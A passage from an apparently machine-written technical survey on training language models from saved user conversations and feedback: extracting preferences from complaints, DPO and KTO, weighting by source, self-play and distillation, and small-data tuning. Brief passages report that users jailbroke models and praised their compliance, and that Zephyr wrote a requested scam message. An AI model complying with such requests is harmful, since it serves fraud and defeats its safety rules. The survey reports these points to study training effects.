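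Including users' complaints made little further difference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did this with KTO, a method related to DPO that needs only replies labelled good or bad, not matched pairs, and GPT-4's figure rose from 78 to 79 per cent.

### From a complaint to a preference pair

Shi and colleagues turn users' complaints into preference pairs, which ordinary conversations lack. GPT-4 first checks each user message for nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude or following the assistant's advice, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision or objecting to the style. In a test on 50 conversations, human annotators agreed with 83 per cent of GPT-4's dissatisfaction labels, but GPT-4 found only 48 per cent of the messages they had marked as dissatisfied. For satisfaction, both figures were about 73 per cent. The annotators often disagreed with each other about dissatisfaction.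 Their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and GPT-4's agreement with them was 0.50.

In the tenant's case, GPT-4 would flag "Too long" as feedback and summarise the preference, perhaps as "the user wants a short message he can send". The conversation up to that point becomes the prompt, and the five paragraphs become the rejected reply. GPT-4 then answers the original question again, given the summary and an instruction to keep the response safe, and that answer becomes the preferred reply. In a second version of the dataset, the student writes both replies itself, one with the summary and one without. In both versions, the user gives the reason for the preference but never sees the preferred reply.

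Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 500 samples. When the judge had a summary of the user's preferences, it chose more than 70 per cent of the preferred replies written by GPT-4 but only about half of those written by smaller models, so they filtered the smaller models' pairs. Without the summary, the judge often chose the reply that ignored the user's wishes, which suggests that a general-purpose AI judge can miss what a particular user wanted.

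The final WildFeedback dataset has 20,281 samples. Three open models trained on it improved on every benchmark, but they also improved with UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 picks the better reply without user feedback. On AlpacaEval 2, a length-corrected measure of how often a model's replies beat those of a GPT-4 model, Phi 3 rose from 24.3 to 34.9 per cent with WildFeedback and to 32.5 per cent with UltraFeedback. Qwen 2 did slightly worse with WildFeedback than with UltraFeedback when GPT-4 wrote the training replies (39.4 against 40.6 per cent), but better when Qwen wrote its own (42.6 against 38.3 per cent). These differences are small, and the users' complaints may not explain them. WildFeedback prompts include earlier turns of real conversations and average 929 tokens, against 159 for UltraFeedback, so the student's task also differs between the two datasets.

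Jin and colleagues used a similar method with Llama 3.1. They asked the model to revise the reply that disappointed the user and added a summary of the user's habits from earlier conversations. To avoid training on GPT's output, they kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new assistant replies, so some complaints may no longer fit the replies before them. Filtering out poor rewrites proved essential, and preference training worked better than SFT on the rewrites alone. Their highest AlpacaEval 2 score, 77.9 per cent, came from a variant that ranks new replies with an existing reward model, so it is weak evidence of the value of complaints.

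The user summaries also show that tastes differ. Among 5,000 WildChat users, 49.9 per cent preferred expansive replies and 36 per cent preferred concise ones.

### Where training on feedback did not help

A user's complaint could help a student model in two ways. It identifies a prompt that the assistant handled badly, and its wording explains what went wrong. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested the two separately. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to 20,000 randomly chosen prompts and to 20,000 prompts whose original replies had drawn complaints. For a further set, they also gave GPT-4o-mini the original reply and the complaint. They then trained Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B on each set with SFT. For comparison, they used KTO to train the models directly on the original replies, labelled by praise or complaint.

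They tested the students on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions that people wrote for the benchmark, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which consists of longer, more complex requests from real users. The scores below are for students trained on data from WildChat, and higher is better.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
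| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original replies labelled by feedback (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New replies, random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies, prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New replies written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints' wording gave the best results on MT-Bench. On WildBench, it gave the worst results of the three sets of new replies, and Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. Selecting prompts that had drawn complaints, without using the complaints' wording, helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench and neither model on WildBench. With data from LMSYS-Chat-1M, even using the wording did not improve Mistral's MT-Bench score over random prompts.

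Liu and colleagues suggest that people already state what they want in WildBench requests, and that a student trained to satisfy unstated wishes may follow stated ones less closely. For example, the tenant's first message doesn't ask for brevity, so a student that learns to answer it with two sentences to the landlord could also learn to skip the legal question.

The rewritten replies may also have been no better. A reward model compared the replies GPT-4o-mini wrote when given the complaint with those it wrote from the first request alone. Even when the reward model was also given the complaint, it rated the replies that used it higher in only 48 per cent of cases for LMSYS-Chat-1M and 44 per cent for WildChat.

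These results don't directly contradict the gains from WildFeedback, because Shi and colleagues followed SFT with DPO and so also used the rejected replies. But the random-prompt control shows that a stronger model's replies can account for much of the improvement that researchers might credit to feedback.

Liu and colleagues found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts in both collections. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of these prompts came from users who were trying to talk a model into breaking its safety rules and praised it when it did. A student trained on praised replies would learn to comply with such requests as if that were good service. Refusals explain few complaints, since they made up less than 3 per cent of replies and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere.

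Detecting feedback in users' messages is also an unsolved problem. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, which is a harder test than checking selected passages. With their improved prompt, GPT-4o-mini reached a precision of 61 per cent and a recall of 36 per cent, so it missed nearly two thirds of the feedback.

### Using a model's expectations about the user

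Other researchers avoid sorting messages and use a language model's own probabilities. Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, start from the idea that a model trained on conversations should expect thanks after a good reply and criticism after a bad one. They wrote 10 positive and 10 negative follow-ups for each of three qualities: understanding, engagingness and following instructions. For one quality, the score of a reply y to a prompt x is

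s(x, y) = average of log p(f⁺ | x, y) − average of log p(f⁻ | x, y),

where f⁺ and f⁻ are the positive and negative follow-ups and p is the model's probability. The final score averages the three qualities. If the five paragraphs made "You didn't adhere to my instructions" relatively likely, their score would fall.

With Llama 3 as the scorer, this method picked the better-rated reply in 66.4 per cent of pairs, averaged over eight benchmarks. Scoring replies by their own log-probability was 56.3 per cent accurate, which fits the earlier finding that raw log-probabilities make poor rewards. Accuracy fell below 58 per cent when Zhang and colleagues removed either the positive or the negative follow-ups, so the formula needs both. Training the scorer on 100,000 written critiques, rephrased as users' remarks, raised accuracy to 71 per cent. The best conventional reward model in the comparison,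 trained on about a million annotated pairs, reached 76.3 per cent.

The scores can also be used to choose pairs for DPO. Llama 3's AlpacaEval 2 result rose from 28.7 to 33.2 per cent when it trained on pairs it had scored itself, while Qwen 2's fell from 29.7 to 28.8 per cent. Both reached about 34 per cent when the pairs were scored by the scorers trained on critiques. None of the follow-ups came from real users, so the method measures what a model has learned about users in general and cannot reveal what this tenant wanted. It also depends on how well the model anticipates a user, which does not simply follow from general ability. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) asked 11 open models to write the user's next message. On a set of difficult science questions, the two gpt-oss models wrote the best follow-ups although they answered fewer questions correctly than their rivals.

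In March 2026, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, combined this use of probabilities with real messages. They run the student over a saved reply twice, once with only the conversation so far and once with the user's next message added to the prompt. Each token y_i of the reply then gets the value

A_i = log[ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ],

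where x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message and y_<i is the reply up to that token. Training makes tokens with positive values more likely and tokens with negative values less likely. With "Too long" in the prompt, the student would probably expect less of the background about tenants' associations, so training would discourage that passage and could leave the useful advice alone. Nobody has to classify the message or write a better reply. A message with no bearing on the reply should change the probabilities little, and Kleine Buening and colleagues report that the method is robust to such messages.

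They show that, under idealised assumptions, the same ratio for a whole reply equals r(x, y) − log Z(x, y), where r is the reward of the user in that conversation. This resembles DPO's implicit reward, but here the normalising term Z depends on the reply as well as the prompt, so it does not automatically cancel in a comparison between two replies.

Training four open models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which provided about 50,000 user reactions, raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 8.2 points for Qwen3-4B and by 0.9 to 2.6 points for the others. Qwen3-4B also lost 1.2 points on difficult maths and coding prompts. The training signal is biased because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the replies in the conversations, so the four models were learning from criticism of another model's text. The gains are modest, but they come from user messages that ordinary SFT leaves out of its loss.

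### Who complains, and who shares

Even perfect extraction would only recover the preferences of people who express them in saved conversations. Shi and colleagues note that users are about twice as likely to give written feedback when they are dissatisfied, so a dataset built from feedback may represent a minority of users.

How a dataset is collected also affects which conversations it includes. WildChat offered free access to ChatGPT in exchange for users' chat histories. LMSYS-Chat-1M came from a site where people compare models, and according to Liu and colleagues it has shorter conversations and more ill-defined tasks. Neither required users to select conversations for publication, whereas Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share. People probably share conversations that impressed, amused or annoyed them, and rarely share routine ones.

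A user who shares a conversation is therefore judging the whole of it, and these judgements change what a student learns. Let π* be the tuned assistant and s(x, y) the chance that a user shares reply y to prompt x. Among shared conversations that begin with x, reply y appears in proportion to π*(y|x) · s(x, y). A student trained on them with SFT learns to reproduce this distribution, so it picks up the sharers' preferences as well as the raters'.

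The effect can be large even when few people share anything. Suppose 60 per cent of an assistant's replies satisfy users, and users share 3 per cent of the satisfying replies and 1 per cent of the rest. Then 82 per cent of the shared replies are satisfying. If users prefer to share blunders, and the two rates are reversed, the figure is 33 per cent. We can't tell from the shared conversations alone which of these happened, because estimating s also requires the conversations people didn't share.

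## How are conversations turned into training for another model?

The simplest use of a saved conversation is to train the student to reproduce the assistant's side of it. That copies the assistant's replies but gives the student nothing worse to compare them with, so developers have found several ways to supply the missing contrast. The main sources of text are these:

| Collection | Size | Assistant | Origin |
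|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Over 400,000 conversations collected, 90,000 published | ChatGPT | Users shared them through a browser plugin that no longer works |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million | 25 models | Visitors to a site for comparing models |
| WildChat | Over 1 million | ChatGPT | Users gave their chat histories in return for free access |
| UltraChat | 1.47 million | GPT-3.5 | Dialogues that the model generated on 30 topics |
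| ShareLM | Over 2.3 million | More than 40 models | Earlier collections, plus chats from volunteers |

Some conversation datasets overlap. In *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) merged WildChat, conversations from LMSYS's site and several smaller datasets into one format, then added a browser plugin to collect more. The plugin holds each chat on the user's computer for 24 hours, during which the user can delete it, and lets them rate a reply or a whole conversation with a thumbs up or down. A thumbs down is much easier to interpret than a written comment such as "Too long". But at its release the plugin recorded only chats with open models, so it added none from the closed assistants that most people use.

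Unlike the others, UltraChat has no human users, so it contains no reactions like the tenant's. GPT-3.5 wrote the dialogues, so the reward that Zeng and colleagues recovered from them came from GPT-3.5's replies.

### The basic recipe

LMSYS's *Vicuna* is the standard example of plain SFT on conversations. Its developers trained Meta's base model LLaMA to write ChatGPT's side of about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations.

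They first cleaned the data by converting the saved web pages back into formatted text and removing inappropriate or poor conversations. Cleaning can also change which preferences the student inherits. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, first trained on all of UltraChat and got a model that made mistakes with capital letters and opened its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. They corrected the capitals, which affected about 5 per cent of the data, filtered out the unwanted phrases, and kept about 200,000 dialogues. The filter thus removed a disclaimer that GPT-3.5's tuning had presumably encouraged.

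Developers next cut long dialogues into pieces that fit the number of tokens the student can process at once, which was 2,048 for Vicuna. If a cut falls just before the tenant's "Too long", the second piece opens with a complaint about a reply that only the first piece contains. A short dialogue would leave most of a sequence empty, so developers often pack several into one.

Each piece then becomes a single string of tokens, with markers that show who is speaking and where each turn ends. If w_t is the token at position t, training minimises

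loss = −Σ m_t · log π_student(w_t | w_<t),

where w_<t is everything before that token, and the mask m_t is 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for the user's. Without the mask, the student would also learn to produce tenants' questions. The marker at the end of the assistant's turn counts towards the loss, because the student has to learn when to stop.

The training is short. Tunstall and colleagues' runs usually took two to four hours on 16 A100 graphics processors. They made one to three passes over their data, with 512 sequences per update and a peak learning rate of 0.00002.

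LMSYS claimed that Vicuna had 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. It got this figure by asking GPT-4 to score both models' answers to 80 questions, then dividing Vicuna's total by ChatGPT's. Such a ratio makes the weaker model look better than it is, because even a mediocre answer scores well above zero. Vicuna looked weaker in the direct comparisons reported in *OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), where GPT-4 was the judge and ties counted as half a win. An early 13-billion-parameter Vicuna won 45 per cent of the time against GPT-3.5 on the same 80 questions, and only 29 per cent on MT-Bench.

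### Weighting conversations by their author

SFT weights every conversation equally, even though ShareGPT mixes text from two assistants of different ability. GPT-4 wrote the replies in about 6,000 of the roughly 70,000 conversations that Wang and colleagues used, and GPT-3.5 wrote those in the rest. Their method, conditioned reinforcement-learning fine-tuning (C-RLFT), bases a crude reward on which model wrote the reply. The reward r_c is 1 for GPT-4 replies and smaller for GPT-3.5 replies. The speaker markers also include the source label c, so the student can distinguish the two models' replies during training.

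The objective is the one from RLHF with a different reference:

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_c),

where π_c is the distribution of replies in the data from assistant c. The best possible student is again a tilted version of the reference, π*(y|x, c) ∝ π_c(y|x, c) · exp(r_c/β), and finding it reduces to weighted SFT. The student maximises

Σ exp(r_c/β) · log π_student(y|x, c)

over the saved replies. In practice, Wang and colleagues simply set the weights to 1 for GPT-4 and 0.1 for GPT-3.5. With 6,000 conversations at full weight and 64,000 at a tenth, the two assistants contribute about equally. When the finished student answers a question, its prompt carries the GPT-4 label.

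In theory, the reward does nothing here. Every reply with the same label has the same reward, so exp(r_c/β) disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, and π* is just π_c. A network that could represent both assistants perfectly would end up the same whatever the weights were. A real network has limited capacity and training time, so the weights influence which assistant it copies more accurately, but the label should do most of the work. The results of removing each part agree with this:

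| Training of the 13-billion-parameter student | Average win rate, % |
|---|---|
| Labels and weights | 77.3 |
| Labels only | 74.0 |
| Weights only | 60.5 |
| Plain SFT, all conversations | 52.7 |
| Plain SFT, GPT-4 conversations only | 64.5 |
| Plain SFT, GPT-3.5 conversations only | 42.8 |

The averages cover three benchmarks on which an AI judge compared the student with older OpenAI models. Adding the GPT-3.5 conversations helped the student when they were labelled, but without labels it did worse than a student trained on GPT-4's conversations alone. This is useful for anyone with a mixed collection, because labelling takes no extra work.

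The method assumes that GPT-4's replies are better than GPT-3.5's. Wang and colleagues checked this by having GPT-4 score 128 conversations from each assistant, and GPT-4's conversations scored higher overall. But GPT-4 may well favour its own style, and the two sets came from different users asking different questions. Even if the ranking holds on average, it is a weak guide to the quality of a single conversation. If GPT-4 wrote the five paragraphs that the tenant rejected, they receive ten times the weight of a short GPT-3.5 reply that another tenant was thankful for. Wang and colleagues concede that judging quality by source may be too simple.

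### Pairing a stronger model's reply with a weaker one's

C-RLFT makes GPT-3.5's replies count for less but never trains the student away from them. To do that, a developer needs two replies to one prompt. The usual training method is then DPO, which for a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l minimises

loss = −log σ( β · log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β · log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] ).

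Here π_ref is the student before preference tuning. The loss falls when tuning raises the probability of the preferred reply by a larger factor than that of the rejected one.

A saved conversation can supply the preferred reply (y_w), and a weaker model can write the rejected one (y_l) for only the cost of running it. Beigi and colleagues trained their best student model this way, using a tuned model's replies as preferred and its baseline's as rejected. The developer has to assume that people would prefer the stronger model's reply.

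Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, tested the assumption in an extreme form, without a tuned assistant. They prompted LLaMA base models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters with a few example dialogues to make them answer like an assistant. For each of 10,000 questions, they generated five replies and ranked them by rule, placing replies higher if they came from larger models or from prompts with more or better examples. They fitted a reward model to the resulting pairs and used it to train a student model called ALMoST.

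The pairs produced by the size rule needed heavy filtering. Kim and colleagues discarded replies with stock failures such as "I don't know", and required the preferred reply to be either longer than the rejected one or not unusually short. They also kept a pair only if a second reward model, trained on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, ranked the two replies the same way. About 13,700 pairs remained. The final reward model picked the reply that people had preferred in 65.2 per cent of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, compared with 71.8 per cent for a model trained on the human comparisons themselves. Without the filter for length and stock phrases, its accuracy fell to 55.5 per cent, which is worse than always choosing the longer reply (59.4 per cent). The model trained only on Stack Exchange votes reached 63.7 per cent, so the size rule added little to those human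 votes.

The rule also fails when the prompts differ. Against Alpaca, an open model trained on InstructGPT's output, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA won 52 of 160 comparisons when its prompt contained carefully written examples. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, more than four times as large, won 39 of 160 with ordinary examples.

People preferred ALMoST to Alpaca in 55 per cent of comparisons, but against Vicuna of the same size, ALMoST won only a quarter and lost half. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's conversations with SFT alone, and it still learned more of what people liked than ALMoST did from its rule.

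More recent work shows that the preferred reply doesn't even have to be good. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that a student can learn more from the difference between two replies than from either reply alone. They removed from UltraFeedback the replies written by models about as good as their students or better. SFT on the remaining preferred replies lowered the average benchmark score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same replies, paired with the rejected ones, raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

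Geng and colleagues showed the mechanism in a simpler experiment with a small Llama model that normally wrote 5.9 sections with bold headings per reply. After SFT on replies with three such sections, it wrote 4.4. When they used DPO to prefer three sections over two, it wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. Pairs with equal numbers of sections changed almost nothing, and reversing the preference brought the count down to 1.1. SFT pulls the student towards the amount of a feature in the data, while DPO pushes it in the direction of the preferred reply, and the pair doesn't specify how far to go. This makes overshooting a serious risk for preferences about length or caution, which people usually want in moderation.

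For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues started with the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers had collected strong models' replies to 271,000 prompts and had GPT-4o choose between them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to write every preferred reply and a 1.5-billion-parameter one to write every rejected reply, with no judge. Training on these pairs raised Tülu 3's average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original pairs. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model itself scored only 57.5.

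They explain the result with a small mathematical model in which the student and its two teachers are linear classifiers. Each classifier is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on α, the cosine of its angle to the correct direction. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it along the difference between the teachers' directions. That difference always has a component of α_c − α_r towards the truth, where c is the better teacher and r the worse one. The student, whose own cosine is α_0, begins to improve if

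(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 · N,

where N measures how far the difference between the teachers repeats the student's own mistakes. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated mistakes are nearly perpendicular, so N is usually small. For a student that is right 80 per cent of the time and teachers that are right 70 and 60 per cent of the time, at least 90 per cent of teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

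This argument depends on the models' mistakes being unrelated. Language models learn from much the same web text and often from each other's output, so they probably share some mistakes. If all of them are too wordy and the larger model is wordier, N is large and the student becomes even wordier.

The method can also fail when both replies are much better than the student's own. Pairing replies from Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model with replies from its 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions left the student worse than before DPO. The preferred and rejected replies both became less likely during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was learning to avoid good behaviour. Someone who pairs a leading assistant's saved replies with those of a slightly weaker assistant could have the same problem.

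The evidence about human preferences is indirect. The size rule agreed with GPT-4o's judgement on 80.5 per cent of pairs, and Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of disagreement were independent, the rule would match a person's choice only about 59 per cent of the time. Most of the 11 benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics or code, where larger models are more often right. The results therefore show that a difference in ability carries over to a student, but they are much weaker evidence about tone, length or caution, where a larger model has no obvious advantage.

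### Pairing the teacher's reply with the student's own

A developer can also have the student, instead of a weaker model, write the rejected replies. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) call this method SPIN in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. The current student replies to each saved prompt, and the developer trains it with DPO's loss, using the saved reply as preferred and the student's as rejected. The improved student then writes the replies for the next round and serves as the new reference model. As the student's replies become indistinguishable from the saved ones, the pairs provide less contrast for training.

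Chen and colleagues took a model already trained with SFT on UltraChat and trained it further with SPIN, reusing 50,000 of the same dialogues. One round gave results comparable to DPO on 62,000 new preference pairs, and the second round did better than DPO on most of the test datasets. This suggests that the model had not learned everything it could from the dialogues during SFT.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, derive a closely related method, implicit reward-learning fine-tuning (IRFT), from inverse reinforcement learning. They look for the reward whose best model makes the saved replies most likely. The gradient of this objective is the average of

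∇ log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] − ∇ log[ π(ỹ|x) / π_ref(ỹ|x) ],

where y is the saved reply and ỹ is one that the student has just written. The gradient ∇ gives the change in the student's parameters that would raise each quantity fastest. Training therefore makes the saved reply more likely and the student's own reply less likely.

On average, this has the same gradient as SFT. The reference model is fixed, so it contributes nothing to the gradient of either term. The second term's gradient then averages to zero over the student's own replies, because making some replies more likely makes others less likely. That leaves ∇ log π(y|x), the SFT gradient.

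Any advantage must therefore come from how Li and colleagues implement the formula. They reuse each batch of student replies for many updates, so the replies soon come from an out-of-date student and the second term no longer cancels. They also put the difference between the two log-ratios inside log σ, as DPO does, so a pair gets less weight once the student clearly separates the two replies. SPIN is the special case in which the student writes a new batch only once per round.

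The gains were modest. On the SFT model that Chen and colleagues used, the average over six standard tests rose from 59.48 to 60.32 after one round of SPIN and 61.02 after two. The best IRFT run, which generated replies more often, reached 61.03, only 0.01 points above SPIN. Generating replies even more often gave 60.25. The tests cover subjects such as science and school mathematics, so they don't measure whether people liked the student's replies better.

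Li and colleagues ran a more relevant experiment with Anthropic's human comparisons. They trained only on the replies that people had preferred, then measured the probabilities of both replies in held-out comparisons. The SFT model gave more probability to the rejected replies, while the model trained with IRFT gave more to the preferred ones, although it had never seen a rejected reply. So a contrast with the student's own text can bring out some human preferences, but not reliably. Zeng and colleagues found that SPIN's implicit reward was worse than chance at picking the better reply.

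Both methods assume that the saved reply is better than what the student would write. That was reasonable when a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 was learning from ChatGPT. A current open model may answer many ShareGPT questions better than GPT-3.5 did, but SPIN would still train it to prefer the old answers. The same problem arises when a strong teacher's saved reply is bad. In the tenant's case, a student that already gave a two-sentence answer would learn to write five paragraphs.

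### Having a strong model grade the replies

A developer can also have a strong model judge the replies, rather than assume that one source is always better. Tunstall and colleagues did this for Zephyr, a student based on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They started with SFT on their cleaned version of UltraChat, then used UltraFeedback, in which four different models answer each of 64,000 prompts and GPT-4 scores every answer for qualities such as honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. They used the answer with the highest average score as y_w and picked y_l at random from the other three, to keep the pairs varied and make the task harder. They then trained on these pairs using DPO with β = 0.1.

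They trained Mistral in four ways to find out which steps mattered, then compared the results on two benchmarks judged by GPT-4. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval gives the percentage of comparisons won against an older OpenAI model.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| SFT on dialogues | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| SFT on dialogues, then SFT on the top-scored replies | 6.19 | 78.5 |
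| SFT on dialogues, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 |

DPO failed without SFT because the model never learned the format of a conversation. In one example it answered the question and then kept printing empty speaker markers. The third row is the most informative because it uses the same preferred replies as the fourth. Training the student to imitate those replies made it worse, but training it to prefer them over worse replies made it better on MT-Bench. This fits Geng and colleagues' later results.

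SFT accounts for most of the progress. Further training with DPO improved the model further, and the released version reached 7.34 on MT-Bench and 90.6 per cent on AlpacaEval. Tunstall and colleagues describe the gain from DPO as large on both benchmarks, but the AlpacaEval scores with and without DPO differ by 0.4 points, and each has a standard error of about 1.2. The released model beat the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had tuned on human comparisons, on MT-Bench (where Llama 2 scored 6.86) but was slightly behind it on AlpacaEval.

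Grading needs a weaker assumption than the other methods, because a judge can notice when the stronger model has given a poor answer, but the judge's preferences must still match people's. Zephyr's results can't show whether they do, since GPT-4 both supplied the training preferences and evaluated the resulting model. Tunstall and colleagues note that GPT-4 is known to favour models distilled from it, and to favour long replies even when they are wrong. A judge also has to know what the user wanted. Shi and colleagues found that without a summary of the user's wishes, GPT-4 often chose the reply that ignored them, so it could easily have preferred the tenant's five paragraphs.

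The student also doesn't learn preferences that the grading leaves out. Tunstall and colleagues aimed for helpfulness and did not address safety. When asked for a scam text message, Zephyr wrote one both before and after DPO, although after DPO it added a note that the message was for educational purposes.

UltraFeedback's pairs come from newly written replies, so with this method the developer needs only the user's question from a saved conversation.

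### Scoring the student's own words

All of these methods show the student complete replies. On-policy distillation gives more detailed feedback. The student writes a reply, and the teacher then calculates how probable it finds each token the student chose. Training minimises the average, over the student's own replies, of

Σ [ log π_student(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_teacher(y_t | x, y_<t) ],

which is KL(π_student ‖ π_teacher). Suppose the student writes that scuff marks usually count as "damage", where the teacher would almost always say "normal wear and tear". The teacher gives "damage" a tiny probability, so the sum jumps at exactly that word, and training discourages it there without touching the rest of the sentence.

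SFT can't do this, because it trains the student to continue text the teacher wrote. Once the student has written "damage", it's continuing a reply the teacher would never have begun, and no saved conversation shows how to recover. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores whatever the student writes, including what comes after a mistake.

But a saved conversation doesn't include the probability of "damage", and the developer usually can't get it from a closed assistant. Chi and colleagues used a discriminator as a substitute, but it gives only one number for a whole reply. A closed assistant can also grade the student's replies, but a grade is far less detailed than a probability for every token.

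On-policy distillation would still copy the whole of the teacher's behaviour. To transfer only the effect of preference tuning, a developer needs the teacher's probabilities from before and after. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, show what becomes possible with both. They tuned a small model on preference pairs and calculated its log-ratio, log(tuned / untuned), for each reply in a dataset. They then trained a larger model to minimise

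(1/|y|) · ( γ · log[ π_large(y|x) / π_large,ref(y|x) ] − log[ π_small,tuned(y|x) / π_small,ref(y|x) ] )²,

where |y| is the length of the reply and γ controls how strongly the larger model responds. A smaller γ exaggerates the change that tuning made to the small model. The method raised the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 assistant on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, from 39.7 to 49.6 per cent.

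Zhu and colleagues report that training works even on replies that people had rejected. The text of the replies hardly matters because the preference signal is in the two sets of probabilities, which saved conversations don't include.

### What developers of open models do now

Few developers still train on saved replies unchanged. Geng and colleagues wrote that the usual open recipe in mid-2025 relied heavily on strong models to write and judge the replies. The Allen Institute built Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 this way. The recipe is essentially Zephyr's method with more prompts and better models.

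Later that year, Ettinger and colleagues adopted delta learning for *Olmo 3*. A large Qwen 3 model wrote the preferred replies, and a much smaller one wrote the rejected replies. They also reused WildChat's prompts, often with newer replies, which shows that conversation collections now serve partly as sources of prompts.

A student model trained this way can still pick up human preferences, but they are the ones that shaped Qwen 3 or GPT-4.1 rather than the ChatGPT that WildChat's users were talking to. The tenant's question about the deposit may well end up in the training data without the two sentences he was happy with.

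## How few conversations are enough?

LMSYS trained Vicuna on about 70,000 conversations, and a public SFT dataset for Tülu 3 has 939,344 examples, according to *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026). Researchers have made usable assistants with far fewer examples. A thousand examples, or even three placed in a prompt, can get a base model to give polite, well-organized answers. They improve its mathematics and its handling of rare situations much less.

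In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities as a base model, and that tuning only teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model that has read millions of web pages can already follow a tenant's question about a deposit with either good advice or a second tenant's complaint, and tuning makes it give the advice. Teaching it which format to use should therefore take few examples.

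### Examples that people wrote

In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, Askell, Bai and colleagues described a way to prompt a base model to act as an assistant in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They placed 14 invented conversations before each user's request, without changing the model's weights. Two of the researchers, who worked at Anthropic, wrote the conversations, which totalled about 4,600 words and showed a person talking with an assistant who was always polite, helpful and accurate. The base models continued in the same manner. They also became better at picking the more helpful, honest or harmless of two replies, and the largest models did best. None of the 14 conversations showed a refusal, yet the models often declined to help with something harmful, presumably by drawing on what the base model already associated with a polite and careful assistant.

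Such a prompt takes up space in every conversation, so Askell and colleagues also trained the model to behave without the prompt as it had behaved with it. They minimised

KL( p_0(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) ),

where C is the 14 conversations, X is other text, p_0 is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. Contractors preferred the version with the prompt only about 53 per cent of the time. Plain SFT on the conversations does something different. After the numbers 1 to 63 in a prompt, a model expects 64, but a model fine-tuned on that list doesn't begin its next text with 64. It has only learned that such lists are common. Askell and colleagues found that prompting can work better than fine-tuning when the dataset is tiny.

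For LIMA, Zhou and colleagues at Meta trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model with SFT alone on 1,000 examples, none written by an AI assistant. They took 400 answers from Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 examples from an existing task collection, and wrote the last 200 answers themselves. Human preferences influenced the selection through votes, since each Stack Exchange answer had to be the top answer and have a score of at least 10.

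Crowdworkers compared LIMA's replies with those of other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's reply at least as good in 65 per cent of comparisons with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with RLHF, but preferred GPT-4's reply to LIMA's in 57 per cent. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of quantity directly by training a 7-billion-parameter model on increasingly large samples from Stack Exchange. ChatGPT's ratings of the model's helpfulness stayed flat as the sample grew 16-fold. Filtering the answers for quality and style, while keeping their number at 2,000, raised the rating by half a point on a six-point scale. The flat result is the best evidence that more data adds nothing, but it covers only one website and one kind of rating.

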